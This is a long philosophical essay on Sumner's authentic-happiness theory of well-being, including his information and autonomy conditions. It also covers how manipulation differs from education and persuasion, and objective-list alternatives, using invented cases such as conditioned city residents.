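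Hawkins explains that a person is satisfied in Sumner's sense when she judges that her life measures up to her standards and also feels fulfilled by it. Sumner prefers satisfaction to pleasure because people sometimes care more about other things. Mathison (2018), in *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, recounts Sumner's example of Sigmund Freud, who took only aspirin while dying of cancer because stronger drugs stopped him from thinking clearly. Someone who measures well-being by pleasant and painful sensations has to say that Freud made a mistake, whereas Sumner would judge the choice by Freud's own priorities.

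### What she would say if she knew

Under the information condition, a missing fact matters only if learning it would change the person's own judgment of her life, or of some part of it that she cares about. People can therefore meet the condition without knowing everything about their lives.

Suppose Nora spends twenty years with a husband who has a secret second relationship for most of that time. She would have rated those years at 9, but after his death she finds letters that reveal the relationship. She might decide that the marriage she valued never existed and now rate the years at 3. Or she might be hurt but still rate them at 9, because he was good company and a good father. Sumner accepts both reactions. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, quotes his remark that there is "no right answer" to how people should respond when they look back knowing more.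 If Nora would stand by her 9, then on Sumner's view the deception did not reduce her well-being in those years.

Sumner rejects a requirement that beliefs be true because it would dictate to people how much the truth should matter to them. When he stopped believing in God, he did not conclude that he had been badly off as a young believer. He had earlier considered a stricter approach in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (Sumner, 1992), suggesting that a person enjoys a game of tennis only if she is really playing tennis, so someone floating in a tank cannot enjoy one. But in the same article he calls it "excessively puritanical" to hold that reality is always better for people than illusion. He bases his case against mental-state theories on the hurt and anger people feel when they discover a deception. These reactions show that they cared about how things were, not just about how things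 seemed.

The condition concerns what Nora would say, so it applies even if she never finds the letters. Petersen objects that nobody could then know whether her life is going well now. But this is no stranger than being unable to know for certain whether one's husband is faithful.

Mathison raises a more serious difficulty. If Nora would revise her rating to 3, then her well-being was already at 3 before she found the letters, and finding them costs her nothing. He imagines the deceived businessman telling his story to a bartender, who replies that he is no worse off than before. Facts can also be better than a person thinks. Tina is pleased to have come fourth in an Olympic race, and does not know that officials are about to disqualify the three athletes ahead of her for doping. Mathison reports that Sumner would adjust her well-being upwards. With invented ratings, the adjustments look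 like this:

| Person | Satisfaction now | Verdict if informed | Full adjustment | Half adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora, who would revise | 9 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Nora, who would not | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Tina | 7 | 10 | 10 | 8.5 |

Mathison suggests that with a half adjustment, Nora would lose something on the day she finds out. But the adjustment applies the same rate to everybody, which is close to what Sumner disliked about requiring true beliefs. It seems better to separate Nora's verdict on the marriage from what happens to her afterwards. The 3 is her rating of the twenty years. The grief and sleepless nights that follow make the next months worse for her, whatever she decides about the past.

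Neither adjustment works for Tina, who isn't yet enjoying a victory she doesn't know about. The simplest solution is to let missing facts reduce the value of satisfaction but never increase it, so the lower of the first two figures counts. Tina then stays at 7 until she hears the news. This fits the purpose of the condition, which is to test an endorsement someone has actually given.

Petersen also points out that people can change their minds more than once. At 50, Nora may call her marriage a farce, and at 70 she may think it was good after all. She has the same facts both times, but her values have changed. If her latest verdict always has authority, how well off she was at 40 can keep changing for as long as she lives. Sumner does not explicitly say which verdict has authority. He could choose the one she would have given at 40, by the values she held then, if she had read the letters.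 Her opinion at 70 would then be evidence about that verdict but would not replace it.

### Standards of one's own

The tenant already knows all about her damp flat, so more facts would not help her. Sumner has such people in mind when he discusses Sen's examples of the "hopeless beggar" and the "dominated housewife". In a passage that Petersen quotes, he says that "they have never had the opportunity to form their own values at all", but he does not say that their values are wrong. The autonomy condition therefore excludes satisfaction based on standards that come from indoctrination, manipulation or oppressive socialization.

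Nora can decide that her husband's secret does not matter to her, but nobody can waive the autonomy condition. Mathison explains that a person who says she doesn't mind having been indoctrinated may be saying so because of the indoctrination. The condition does not apply to small children and animals, who cannot form standards, so Sumner counts their enjoyment and suffering without adjustment.

Sumner leaves the theory of autonomy open, but he is drawn to John Christman's account. On that account, a value is not authentically someone's own if she would have resisted acquiring it had she paid attention to the process and been free to reflect on it.

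Hawkins gives an example that fits this account well. In Deepa Mehta's film *Water* (2005), set in the 1930s, Hindu widows live in poverty in a special home and beg for their food. A young man tells one of them, Shakuntala, that families invented these rules to avoid the cost of feeding widows. She is shocked, and by the end of the film she asks him to help a seven-year-old widow escape. Once she learns where her standards came from, she is much less committed to them.

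### The horizon problem

Standards instilled by other people survive such a discovery. Hawkins develops Sen's example of the dominated housewife in detail. The woman grew up with loving parents in a community that expects women to be subservient. Her parents forbade her to play with the children of a neighbouring group that did not share this view, and sent her to a school that taught subservience daily and severely punished girls who showed signs of thinking for themselves. As an adult she eats too little because men and boys eat first, but she believes that this is how a wife should live.

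Suppose she now learns how other women live. She can see that they are healthier and have more pleasant lives, but she may still think those lives improper. Christman's test doesn't help either. To resist her schooling as a girl, she would have needed to be suspicious of one-sided teaching already, and she had no reason to be, because she trusted her parents and teachers.

Hawkins calls this the horizon problem. People's values, like their ignorance, can keep them from seeing how bad their circumstances are, and correcting their ignorance may leave those values in place. The problem does not always begin with indoctrination. Celie could learn that she is a talented seamstress and would manage well without her husband, yet still feel that such a life was not for someone like her. Hawkins observes that talented people with low self-esteem can spend years in therapy without their successes changing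 how they feel about themselves.

Her most difficult example adapts the character Quoyle from Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, leaving out the abuse he suffers as a child. In her version he is born unusually sensitive to rejection, and is shy and awkward in a family that admires good looks and assertiveness. He adopts the family's standards to win approval, repeatedly fails to meet them and comes to despise himself. This makes him an easy target for a partner who exploits him. Nobody does anything suspicious to give him his low opinion of himself, and it comes partly from his own temperament, so it is hard to call it inauthentic. Yet it makes him a poor judge of what is good for him.

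Sumner can answer part of this. He requires a feeling of fulfilment as well as a favourable judgement, and the wife, as Hawkins describes her, is usually exhausted and often lonely and sad. So she is not happy in his sense, even though she approves of her life. Hawkins replies that low expectations can distort feelings too. This reply is convincing if we imagine a woman with the same upbringing who really is cheerful. She has enough to eat, likes her days and has never wanted to learn to read. If her standards pass Christman's test, Sumner has to accept her 9.

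Hawkins proposes keeping only half of the individual's authority, so that a person must be able to appreciate her life for it to be good, but need not be able to recognise it as bad for it to be bad. The dominated wife would appreciate a healthier life if she lived it with suitable values, which is why it would be better for her. That sounds right, but the same could be true of Heathwood's Brand-New Life, which anyone would appreciate after taking the complacency pill. Hawkins also seems to rely on the idea that the wife's values prevent her from seeing how bad acute suffering is. This explains why hunger is bad for her whatever she thinks of it, but it helps much less with the case of the cheerful woman who cannot read.

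### Misery on false grounds

Sumner introduced both conditions to deal with people who seem too satisfied, but they produce odd results when applied to unhappy people. Petersen imagines a stranger who points a gun at your head, says he will kill you when he reaches ten, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy. If you had known that, you would not have been terrified, so the information condition seems to imply that the experience was not bad for you. Mathison describes Frank, who sinks into depression because he wrongly believes that Jim does not love him. Jim's secret love hardly seems to make Frank's depression any less bad for him.

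Mathison would drop both conditions for unhappiness. He notes that this fits awkwardly with Sumner's reason for having them. If people need information to judge their actual lives, they should need it for unfavourable judgements too. But Sumner may not need a special rule for unhappiness, because the difference between happiness and misery can come from people's own verdicts. People who discover a deception often withdraw the claim that their lives were going well, but they rarely withdraw the claim that they suffered. Once you learned that the gun was a toy, you would probably still say that those ten seconds were among the worst of your life. Frank would say that he had been wretched, though for no reason.

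This does not work for autonomy. In another of Mathison's examples, George is an optimist until he joins a cult whose leader teaches that life is nasty and the world is about to end. George now thinks his life is going terribly, by standards that are not his own. Discounting his misery for that reason would imply that he is better off than he feels, even though being in a cult does little to improve his situation. Mathison seems right to drop the autonomy condition here. Sumner counts an animal's suffering without asking whether the animal is autonomous, and he can treat George's the same way.

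Sumner's theory has more trouble with harms that the victim never notices. Tupa (2010) argues in *A Critique of Sumner's Account of Welfare* that the theory has several counter-intuitive implications, and cites with approval David Boonin's assumption that a woman who is raped and never learns of it is worse off. Sumner can say that her satisfaction counts for less if she would revise it on learning what happened. But he also holds that nothing can make a life better or worse unless it affects the person's experience, directly or indirectly. Mathison thinks these two claims are inconsistent.

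They can be reconciled if hidden facts can cancel the value of satisfaction but cannot add anything bad of their own. But a woman who was already miserable has no satisfaction to cancel, so the crime would not reduce her well-being. Sumner cannot easily reply that the crime wronged her without making her worse off, because he thinks well-being is the only thing that matters morally for its own sake. This objection succeeds, at least against his theory as a whole.

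### Too subjective, or not subjective enough

In *Authentic Happiness*, Bognar (2010) distinguishes extreme from moderate subjectivism and argues that Sumner's conditions of authenticity lead him to the extreme kind. This is an understandable reading because if a man in a tank would not mind learning where he is, the information condition does not discount his satisfaction. Sumner accepts this, and asks who we are to say that comfort found in a fantasy should count for nothing.

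Fewer people would pass this way than it may seem. Petersen suggests we might be less inclined to call the businessman badly off if he preferred not to know the truth. But someone who avoids the truth because it would upset him does care about it, so his satisfaction fails the test. If a government has trained people not to care, their satisfaction fails the autonomy condition. A man who is naturally indifferent to the truth would still pass, and anyone who thinks he is missing something will want a less subjective theory. Plant argues that philosophers should be ready to abandon subjectivism altogether, despite its intuitive appeal.

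In *Happiness: From Subjectivity to Objectivity*, Neera Badhwar criticizes Sumner's rejection of objective standards. She argues that he counts even plainly inauthentic people as authentic, and that a plausible account of authenticity would itself be an objective standard for a worthwhile life. One might add that Sumner already has an objective standard, because he demands autonomy even from people who don't value it.

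Sumner can reply that autonomy is not an extra good, like friendship or knowledge. If a husband fills in his wife's survey form, his answer is not her opinion at all. A rating she gives by standards that someone else has planted in her may not be her opinion either. This is a good reply as long as the test of autonomy concerns only the origin of her standards. But if the dominated wife passes and Sumner makes the test stricter until she fails, he would be choosing the test to exclude standards he already thinks are bad for her, as Badhwar would expect.

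### No value, or weak evidence

If a resident rates her satisfaction at 9 but that satisfaction fails one of Sumner's conditions, it may do her no good, or her rating may only be poor evidence of how well off she is. Sumner's wording supports both readings. He writes that satisfaction "counts as well-being only when it is autonomous", but he says more cautiously that a misinformed endorsement's "authority is open to question".

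Petersen's hospital example makes the first reading hard to accept. You have time to visit only one of two dying people. The first would be overjoyed because he believes you like him, though you don't and would come only to ease your conscience. If he learned the truth, he would say the visit had done him no good. The second knows how you feel and would be slightly cheered. If misinformed happiness has no value, and only well-being matters morally, the first person's joy gives you no reason to visit him. Sumner mentions that such happiness may have some value, but Petersen points out that information would then not be necessary for well-being.

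The first reading has even stranger results for autonomy. According to Mathison, Sumner said in conversation that the well-being of someone who lacks autonomy is "undefined", meaning that it has no level at all rather than a level of zero. If a city's schools had conditioned all its residents, for example, nobody could say whether a new hospital had made them better off. Yet Sumner himself requires a complete theory of well-being to give everyone's level of well-being in every situation.

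On the second reading, a rating that fails the test is still evidence, but other evidence can easily outweigh it. This works well for information, because Nora's 9 can be evidence of the verdict she would give if she knew about the letters. A conditioned resident's 9 is harder to interpret. It might be evidence of the verdict she would give after a different upbringing, but that upbringing might have made her want different things. It might instead be evidence that she has goods such as health and friendship, which benefit her whatever her standards are. Treating the rating this way is sensible, but it means giving up Sumner's theory.

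The second reading is still more useful, even for people who reject the theory. On this reading, the dying man's joy can be good for him, and so can the better mood of residents who drink the drugged water. It also suggests how to check a rating. An interviewer could tell the residents the truth about crime, water and pensions, or about the drug, and ask the question again. Someone who was cheerful about burglary figures across town might repeat her 9, but the mother whose disabled son's fund is empty probably would not. The check would fail with residents whom the schools had conditioned from birth, because they could learn everything about their upbringing and still want exactly what the city provides. The interviewer would have to judge the schooling itself or look at how they live.

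## How manipulation differs from education and persuasion

To judge the conditioned residents' schooling, we need to know how it differs from ordinary schooling, which also shapes what children want, as do parents, friends and books. John Christman begins *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) by granting that no person is self-made. If every outside cause made a value inauthentic, nobody would have values of their own, and Sumner's autonomy condition would discount everyone's satisfaction.

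Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not make all influence equally acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of Jones, who is riding a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people, and who takes advantage of the crowding to push a rival for a job out of the door. The push is wrong even though some bumping was unavoidable. Likewise, adults cannot help influencing children, but that does not entitle a city to train children to want whatever is cheapest to provide.

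Nora Ammann's *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others are not. Ammann illustrates the difference with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to concerts. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological techniques on its members. Both end up with the same love of jazz, so whatever is wrong in Elsa's case must lie in how she came to love it.

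### Approving of one's own desires

Some philosophers nevertheless think that only a person's present state of mind matters. In *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, Rostbøll (2004) sets out the best-known theory of this kind, Harry Frankfurt's from 1971. Frankfurt distinguishes wanting to do something from wanting a particular desire to move you. An unwilling addict wants the drug but hates being moved by that desire, so the craving acts on him like an outside force. A willing addict has the same craving but is glad of it, and Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug of his own free will. The theory sensibly implies that the morning craving of Parfit's addict is not fully her own, because she would prefer to be without it.

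Frankfurt's theory fails when a manipulator implants the approval along with the desire. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, describes a woman who became exceptionally nice through hard work. Overnight, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer. Suppose she wakes up wholeheartedly approving of her new desires. Frankfurt accepted what his theory implies about such people, writing that if someone is fully behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". But he was discussing moral responsibility, and one could agree that the woman is responsible for what she does next without using her new standards to measure how well her life is going.

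Frankfurt later added that a person must be satisfied with the desires she approves of, meaning she has no interest in changing them. Rostbøll replies that such satisfaction can simply happen to someone, so we also need to know how she came to be satisfied. Frankfurt's addition is an especially weak test of engineered satisfaction because it would use one kind of satisfaction to show that another is genuine, and a school that conditions children can produce both.

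*Beyond History* (Weimer, 2009) discusses "psychological twins", two people with the same beliefs, desires and abilities. One developed them in the ordinary way, while brainwashers implanted the other's against her will. Anyone who thinks that only the first is autonomous has to base that judgment on their pasts. Requiring a person's desires to fit together over her whole life would not rule out manipulation because, as Christman points out, brainwashers can manipulate an entire life coherently.

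### Looking at how the desire arose

Gerald Dworkin's remedy was to require "procedural independence". A person must approve of her desires, and her approval must not come from manipulation, deception or similar interference. The woman with the killer's values fails this test. But to apply it, we must already be able to tell manipulation from teaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) notes that it is hard to say which kinds of reasoning undermine autonomy without relying on the idea of autonomy itself.

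Christman tried to say what a good history consists of. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions, which in plainer words are that a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if:

- she did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention;
- her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection;
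- her reflection was minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Christman can use the middle condition to answer part of Hawkins's story about the dominated wife. The wife's school severely punished girls for thinking for themselves, which surely inhibits reflection. But her subservience could pass the test if the school had punished nobody and kind teachers had never mentioned any other way to live.

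The test also excludes too much. Imagine a boy who fights every piano lesson for six years because he can see that his parents are trying to make him love music. They succeed, and at forty he plays every evening. He resisted the development of his desire to play while paying close attention to it, so by the 1991 conditions that desire is not autonomously his.

Christman has since revised his theory. According to Weimer, the newer test is whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected on its history. The pianist would not, so he passes. But Weimer suspects that this version has trouble with psychological twins, because a person's present psychology determines how she would react to her history. The manipulators could give the woman with the killer's values a lasting gratitude for what they did to her, and she could then pass too. A test based on what people felt at the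 time would exclude the pianist.

Mele looks instead at how a person's values change. According to Weimer, Mele regards a value as compelled if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life and she is now practically unable to get rid of it. Those capacities include assessing and revising her values through informed reflection. The overnight change bypassed them completely, while the pianist could always use them and could give up music if he came to think it a waste of time.

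Mele's requirement rules out certain events in a person's history, but she need not have made herself. He imagines Athena, who magically comes into existence as an adult with a full set of values and a robust ability to shed them. If such a being is possible, he thinks, she could have her values autonomously although she chose none of them. This is a good reply to the worry that nobody is self-made, but it helps less with the city's nurseries, because a baby has no capacity for critical reflection to bypass.

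### Definitions of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The secret drug in the water fits this definition. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are usually obvious to their targets. The city's campaign to lower expectations could be just as open. A tenant might know who paid for the posters and what they were meant to achieve, and still lose her wish for a dry flat after seeing them every day for ten years.

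Robert Noggle's definition covers the posters better. In 1996 he described manipulation as an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, for example, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. This definition may miss emotional blackmail, since a woman who gives in because her brother threatens to sulk may have no false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle has since extended his account to cover such pressure, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement.

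A more serious problem here is who decides what counts as faulty. In Noggle's 1996 version, a manipulator tries to instil an attitude that he himself considers faulty. Teachers who sincerely believe that wives should be subservient would then not be manipulating the girls in their class by teaching them this. Other philosophers use an objective standard, under which the teachers would be manipulating the girls if that belief is in fact mistaken. But we can apply that standard only if we already know what the girls ought to want. Even if we can know this, the definition cannot then serve as a neutral test of whose standards are authentic.

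Cass Sunstein describes manipulation as influence that does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. This definition fits the drug and subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. However, a photograph of a smoker's diseased lungs works partly by disgust and is not obviously manipulative. Nor is asking a child how she would feel if someone took her toy. Sunstein himself doubts that anyone can capture the everyday concept precisely, although he wants a legal right against some forms of manipulation. Shlomo Cohen goes further and argues that there is no sharp boundary around manipulation, only influences that resemble the clear cases more or less closely.

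### The regress of upbringing

All the autonomy tests rely at some point on a person's judgement, which also has causes. Suppose a woman of thirty reviews what her school taught her and approves of it, judging it by ideas of honesty and fairness that she absorbed at home before she was six. She could review those ideas too, but only by using other things her parents and teachers gave her. If a review counted only when an earlier autonomous review had approved its standards, she would have needed to be autonomous before she had any standards. Frankfurt's theory leads to a similar regress, since we can ask whether a person approves of the desire by which she approves of her other desires.

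Some philosophers, known as incompatibilists, conclude that people don't govern themselves if causes outside their control fully determine their motives. If all our motives have such causes, then on this view neither Daniel nor Elsa is self-governing, and the view gives us no way to distinguish a cult's influence from a library's.

A more useful reply sets a threshold of competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes basic autonomy from an ideal of complete authenticity that few people may ever reach. Someone has basic autonomy if she is independent enough to answer for what she does and speak for herself. A plausible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults. On this approach, once the woman of thirty can reason and control herself well enough, her approval counts, and nobody needs to trace it to her childhood.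 Similarly, we trust a pupil's long division without asking whether she agreed to learn it.

We can check someone's long division against the right answer, but the autonomy condition was meant to avoid telling people what to value. A resident whom the city has conditioned might also be competent by any ordinary standard. She might run a hospital, spot bad arguments and keep her temper, yet never think of applying these abilities to the city. The competence threshold explains why an ordinary upbringing is compatible with autonomy, but it may also count her conditioning as compatible.

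Another reply requires that people remain able to revise their values when they find good reason to. Demanding this of every value would be too strict, since a mother may be unable to stop loving her son whatever anyone tells her, and her love is no less her own. A more reasonable test is whether people can learn about other ways to live, think about them without fear and act on what they conclude. Ammann similarly asks how far someone directs the change in their own values, and whether they can slow it, stop it or change its course. Daniel could have stopped going to concerts at any time, whereas Elsa's cult used methods that undermined her ability to choose freely. Small children can't direct their own upbringing, so the test for them is what it leaves them able to do later.

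Openness to revision avoids the regress because it doesn't require a first, uncaused choice. A girl who learns both obedience and honesty at school can later use honesty to question obedience, although she chose neither. It also explains what is wrong with the kind teachers who never mention other ways to live, since their pupils have little they can use to question the lessons. The drawback is that autonomy becomes a matter of degree, because every school leaves something out and no exact number of omissions turns teaching into conditioning.

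### Religious upbringing

Two invented families belong to the same strict church and teach their daughters the same doctrines. One daughter has friends outside the church, reads what she likes and knows that her parents will still welcome her if she leaves. The other is not allowed to speak to outsiders. Her parents teach her that doubt is a sign of wickedness, and the church shuns anyone who leaves. At forty, both women are devout and rate their lives at 9.

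The second woman's faith seems less her own because her upbringing made doubt frightening and meant she would lose a great deal by leaving. The doctrines don't explain the difference. Nor does the fact that both women would probably have believed something else if they had grown up elsewhere, since that is true of most atheists too. The second woman may still be autonomous if she has faced those fears and thought the matter through, so her upbringing is a reason for an interviewer to ask further questions before discounting her answer.

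A harder question is whether someone can promise to obey and remain autonomous. Suppose the first daughter becomes a nun after years of careful thought. Philosophers who require only procedural independence can accept her choice as autonomous. Others hold that people who live under someone else's command are not autonomous, however freely they entered that life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this view would reserve autonomy for ways of life that the theorist already finds acceptable. That is a strong reason to prefer the procedural view when the question is whether the nun's standards are her own.

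### Psychotherapy

Psychotherapists deliberately change feelings and desires, often with little argument. A man who is terrified of dogs may already know that his neighbour's spaniel is harmless. His therapist has him spend time near dogs until the fear fades. This might count as manipulation under a strict reading of Sunstein's definition, but it leaves the man better able to act on what he already believes. He also chose the goal and can stop at any session. Christman makes the more general point, in a footnote, that if someone needs therapy before she can reflect on her motives, then therapy is necessary for her autonomy.

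Therapists can also use therapy to manipulate. Suppose a woman tells her therapist she wants to leave her husband. The therapist disapproves of divorce, and over months he persuades her that this wish is merely a symptom of her fear of intimacy. She may end up calmer and grateful. But he has taught her to treat every future doubt about her marriage as evidence of that fear, which makes it harder for her to discover that she was right to want to leave.

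### Agreeing beforehand to be changed

Consent seems to be the clearest way to make a change of values legitimate. Christman argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to be formed that way. Mele's condition for excusing people whose values were suddenly transformed also applies only if they did not consent to the manipulation.

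Mele's example of Alice shows that a desire acquired with consent can later stop being autonomous. Alice, an addiction specialist, decides after careful reflection to make herself addicted to heroin so that she can experience certain effects directly. Later she realizes that the experiment is more dangerous than she thought and judges it best to get rid of the desire, but she can't. She acquired the desire autonomously, but Mele concludes that she no longer possesses it autonomously. He therefore proposes that a person autonomously possesses a desire only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to do so.

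If the drug also prevents Alice from ever judging that she should stop, she meets Mele's proposed requirement, because she no longer thinks it best to lose the desire. But she seems to have less control over her life than before, when she could at least see her mistake. Heathwood's complacency pill works this way, since it makes a person stop missing the life she gave up. Perhaps nobody wronged her, because she consented beforehand, but her later contentment cannot show that she chose well.

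Consent to a change in one's desires counts for more when the change is reversible. A man who thinks he cares too much about money might take a drug that weakens this desire for six months. Afterwards, he could compare the two ways of living and decide whether to take the drug again. His comparison would not be perfectly neutral, because his love of money would have returned, but he could draw on six months of experience that he lacked when he first agreed.

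### Wronged without being worse off

Manipulation can wrong people and still benefit them. A teacher might trick a student into taking a chemistry class by exaggerating how many of her friends have enrolled. If the student discovers a talent for chemistry and enjoys her work for thirty years, she could reasonably resent the trick, but it would be odd to tell her that her enjoyment is worth less than that of a colleague who enrolled after reading the prospectus. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target. Massimo Renzo, for instance, objects that even a benevolent manipulator does not treat people as free to choose whether and how to pursue their own ends, which can be true even if the student has a very good life.

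*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (2024) examines theories on which being subject to another agent's will affects a person's freedom and responsibility. A standard problem for these theories is a case in which a natural force produces the same change. If a lightning strike, rather than a cult, had given Elsa her love of jazz, nobody would have wronged her, but her evenings at concerts would feel the same and the music would be just as good. If those evenings would be worth less to her than Daniel's are to him, wrongdoing could not be the reason.

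Sumner could reply that a love of jazz implanted by lightning is not Elsa's own either, so satisfaction that depends on it should count for less in both cases. This reply is consistent, but it means that the discount has nothing to do with the cult having wronged her. The discount is also hard to believe if she later leaves the cult, learns exactly what it did to her and keeps going to concerts because she loves them. An objective-list theorist who considers autonomy good in itself can say that the cult deprived Elsa of something valuable, and can weigh that loss against her enjoyment of jazz without calling the enjoyment worthless.

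Elsa's satisfaction with the cult's leader is different, because she treasured his affection and he was only pretending to care about her. Like the deceived businessman's satisfaction, hers is worth less because the love she was happy about did not exist. She may also have lost friends, savings and years of work to the cult. Manipulators often choose what suits themselves, so discovering manipulation is a good reason to look for such losses. It is also a reason to give less weight to what manipulated people say about their lives.

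The city's schools may therefore have wronged the children they conditioned without making all of the children's later satisfaction worthless. A conditioned resident who enjoys an evening with a close friend has a real friend, whatever her teachers intended. But if the schools also taught her not to want work that uses her talents, she may still have lost something even if she is content with a dull job.

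## Theories that look for real goods behind the satisfaction

Some philosophers think a conditioned resident with a dull job is missing out because her life lacks things that are good for people. On their view, it would lack them just as much if she had been born placid. Imagine such a resident, Marta, who is forty, healthy and cheerful, and rates her life at 9. She has colleagues but no close friends, and she has learned nothing new since leaving school. Her job sorting parcels uses a small part of her ability. She knows all this and doesn't mind.

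### What belongs on the list

An objective-list theorist compares Marta's life with a list of goods. James Griffin's list, as Heathwood summarises it, consists of accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Marta has plenty of enjoyment but very little accomplishment or understanding and no deep relations, and it is unclear how much autonomy she has. By Griffin's standards, her life therefore goes poorly even though she enjoys it.

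Heathwood decides what belongs on such a list by comparing cases that differ in only one respect. In one example, Giles is in a coma and will die in two days. In one version the rest of his body is perfectly healthy, and in the other he also has a slightly bruised kidney. The healthier kidney seems to do him no good, so Heathwood concludes that health is valuable only for what it leads to. This matters for engineered satisfaction because, if health is only a means, a drug that stopped tenants from feeling ill would provide part of the benefit of a dry flat, whereas no drug could fully replace friendship if friendship is good in itself.

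Critics ask why a list should contain these goods and no others. Genghis Khan, for example, reportedly thought it best to crush his enemies, take their horses and hear their women lament. Heathwood replies that explanations have to stop somewhere, and that hedonists can't explain why pleasure is good either. The reply is fair, but it leaves people with little except their intuitions for telling a good list from a bad one.

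Martha Nussbaum's list includes health, emotional attachment, practical reason and play, but she asks what people are able to do, not just what they actually do. Someone who fasts could eat, so they are not deprived in the way a starving person is. Nussbaum also counts a person's own developed abilities. If Marta's school never let her practise thinking about how to live, she lacks the capability for practical reason, even though nobody stops her from making friends or taking evening classes.

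### Using human powers

Kraut, following Aristotle, thinks a life goes well when a person regularly exercises her cognitive, emotional and social powers over many years of adulthood, after education has developed them. Aristotle insisted on using these powers because a virtuous person might sleep through his whole life, and nobody would envy him. Marta is awake but hardly uses some of her powers. Kraut denies that individuals are the sole judges of what is good for them, so Marta's 9 does not settle whether her life is going well.

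Kraut also does not think that more years of contentment could make up for what Marta lacks. J. M. E. McTaggart argued that an oyster-like creature with only faint pleasures would have a better life than any human being if it lived long enough. Kraut replies that enough of the higher human goods is worth more than any amount of a lower one, just as a student who writes many C papers never overtakes one who writes a few A papers. He offers no further explanation because he thinks that experience of the higher goods makes their superiority evident. Marta lacks that experience, so she is poorly placed to compare them.

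It is less clear that human nature explains which powers matter. Heathwood points out that only humans cry tears of emotion, but nobody flourishes by crying as much as possible. Every human takes up space, but taking up more of it doesn't make anyone better off. Jealousy and laziness are typical of humans too. A theorist who picks out reason and sociability because they seem worth developing has gone back to a list of goods. This is a problem for the explanation from human nature, but Kraut's judgement of Marta can stand without that explanation, since he also relies on what adults know about the advantages of having grown up.

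### Haybron on fulfilling one's own nature

Daniel Haybron also bases well-being on a person's nature, but on her individual nature rather than human nature in general. In *Happiness, the Self and Human Flourishing* (2008), he argues that well-being consists in self-fulfilment, which consists partly in authentic happiness. By happiness he means a person's emotional condition, including tranquillity, vitality, joy and a readiness to feel them. According to Visak and Balcombe, in *The Applicability of the Self-fulfillment Account of Welfare to Nonhuman Animals*, the theory also includes success in projects connected with a person's identity.

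A review of Haybron's *The Pursuit of Unhappiness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes his example of Henry, who farms because he considers it a worthy occupation. Henry knows he would be happier running a model railway shop, but he doesn't value his happiness much. Haybron thinks Henry would still be better off in the shop, because it suits his emotional nature. Haybron stipulates that no amount of reflection would change Henry's mind, so on his view Henry's well-being cannot depend wholly on what Henry thinks or would think.

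Haybron does not conclude that people are better off whenever they achieve more. In his example, a diplomat named Angela is about to begin a retirement she badly wants when her superiors offer her an important assignment. She accepts because she is better qualified than anyone else. An Aristotelian who thinks that greater excellence always means greater well-being has to say that she benefits, but it seems more natural to say that she makes a sacrifice.

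On Haybron's theory, then, Marta's lack of friends and achievements is bad for her only if her life doesn't suit her. She might be solitary and incurious by temperament, or she might have been a warm, inquisitive child whose schooling made her quiet. Haybron's example of Tom suggests one way to tell which. Tom, recently divorced, is cheerful for most of a holiday with an old friend, but he twice bursts into tears for no apparent reason. A survey would probably record him as happy, although the tears suggest underlying distress. Similar outbursts from Marta would be evidence that her schooling had covered up her nature without changing it.

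Like Sumner, Haybron requires authentic happiness to be informed and autonomous. He adds that it must be a response to a life as rich as an ordinary human one. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this standard seems to bring back the general human nature that Haybron had rejected. If Marta is placid by temperament, her life looks too thin only by comparison with other people's.

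### A planner who supplies the goods

Suppose a more enlightened planner takes over the city. He treats infants so that they will grow up to love friendship, learning and useful work, and he makes sure the city offers all three. One of these children, Ruth, now also rates her life at 9. She has loyal friends, knows a great deal about tides and designs sea walls that protect the harbour.

Autonomy is the only good on Griffin's list that she may lack. She is flourishing by Kraut's standard, since she uses her mature powers every day. It also isn't obvious that the treatment makes any of this worth less to her, since ordinary children don't choose what they grow up to love either.

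For these goods to be fully real, Ruth's love has to respond to what makes them good, so much depends on what the planner has done. He may have made Ruth capable of affection, so that she grows fond of her colleague Ben because he is kind and funny, and would like him less if he became cruel. Or he may have fixed her affection on Ben whatever Ben does, in which case it is doubtful that the two have a real friendship. Likewise, if Ruth would love her work just as much after learning that her walls were flooding the next village, she does not love it for being useful.

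Her love of learning also limits the planner. If she is free to follow it, she may read about the treatment and ask whether the things she loves are worth loving. He can prevent this by hiding the records or making the question seem boring, but then he keeps her from understanding something important about her own life. So a planner cannot give people everything on Griffin's list and also keep complete control over what they want.

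Haybron's theory has more trouble with the planner, because a treatment in infancy can change the nature that a life is supposed to fulfil. The planner could have given Ruth a nature perfectly suited to sorting parcels. Haybron can reply that her happiness would not be autonomous, or her life not rich enough, but the first reply depends on how her happiness arose, and the second again depends on comparing her life with other people's.

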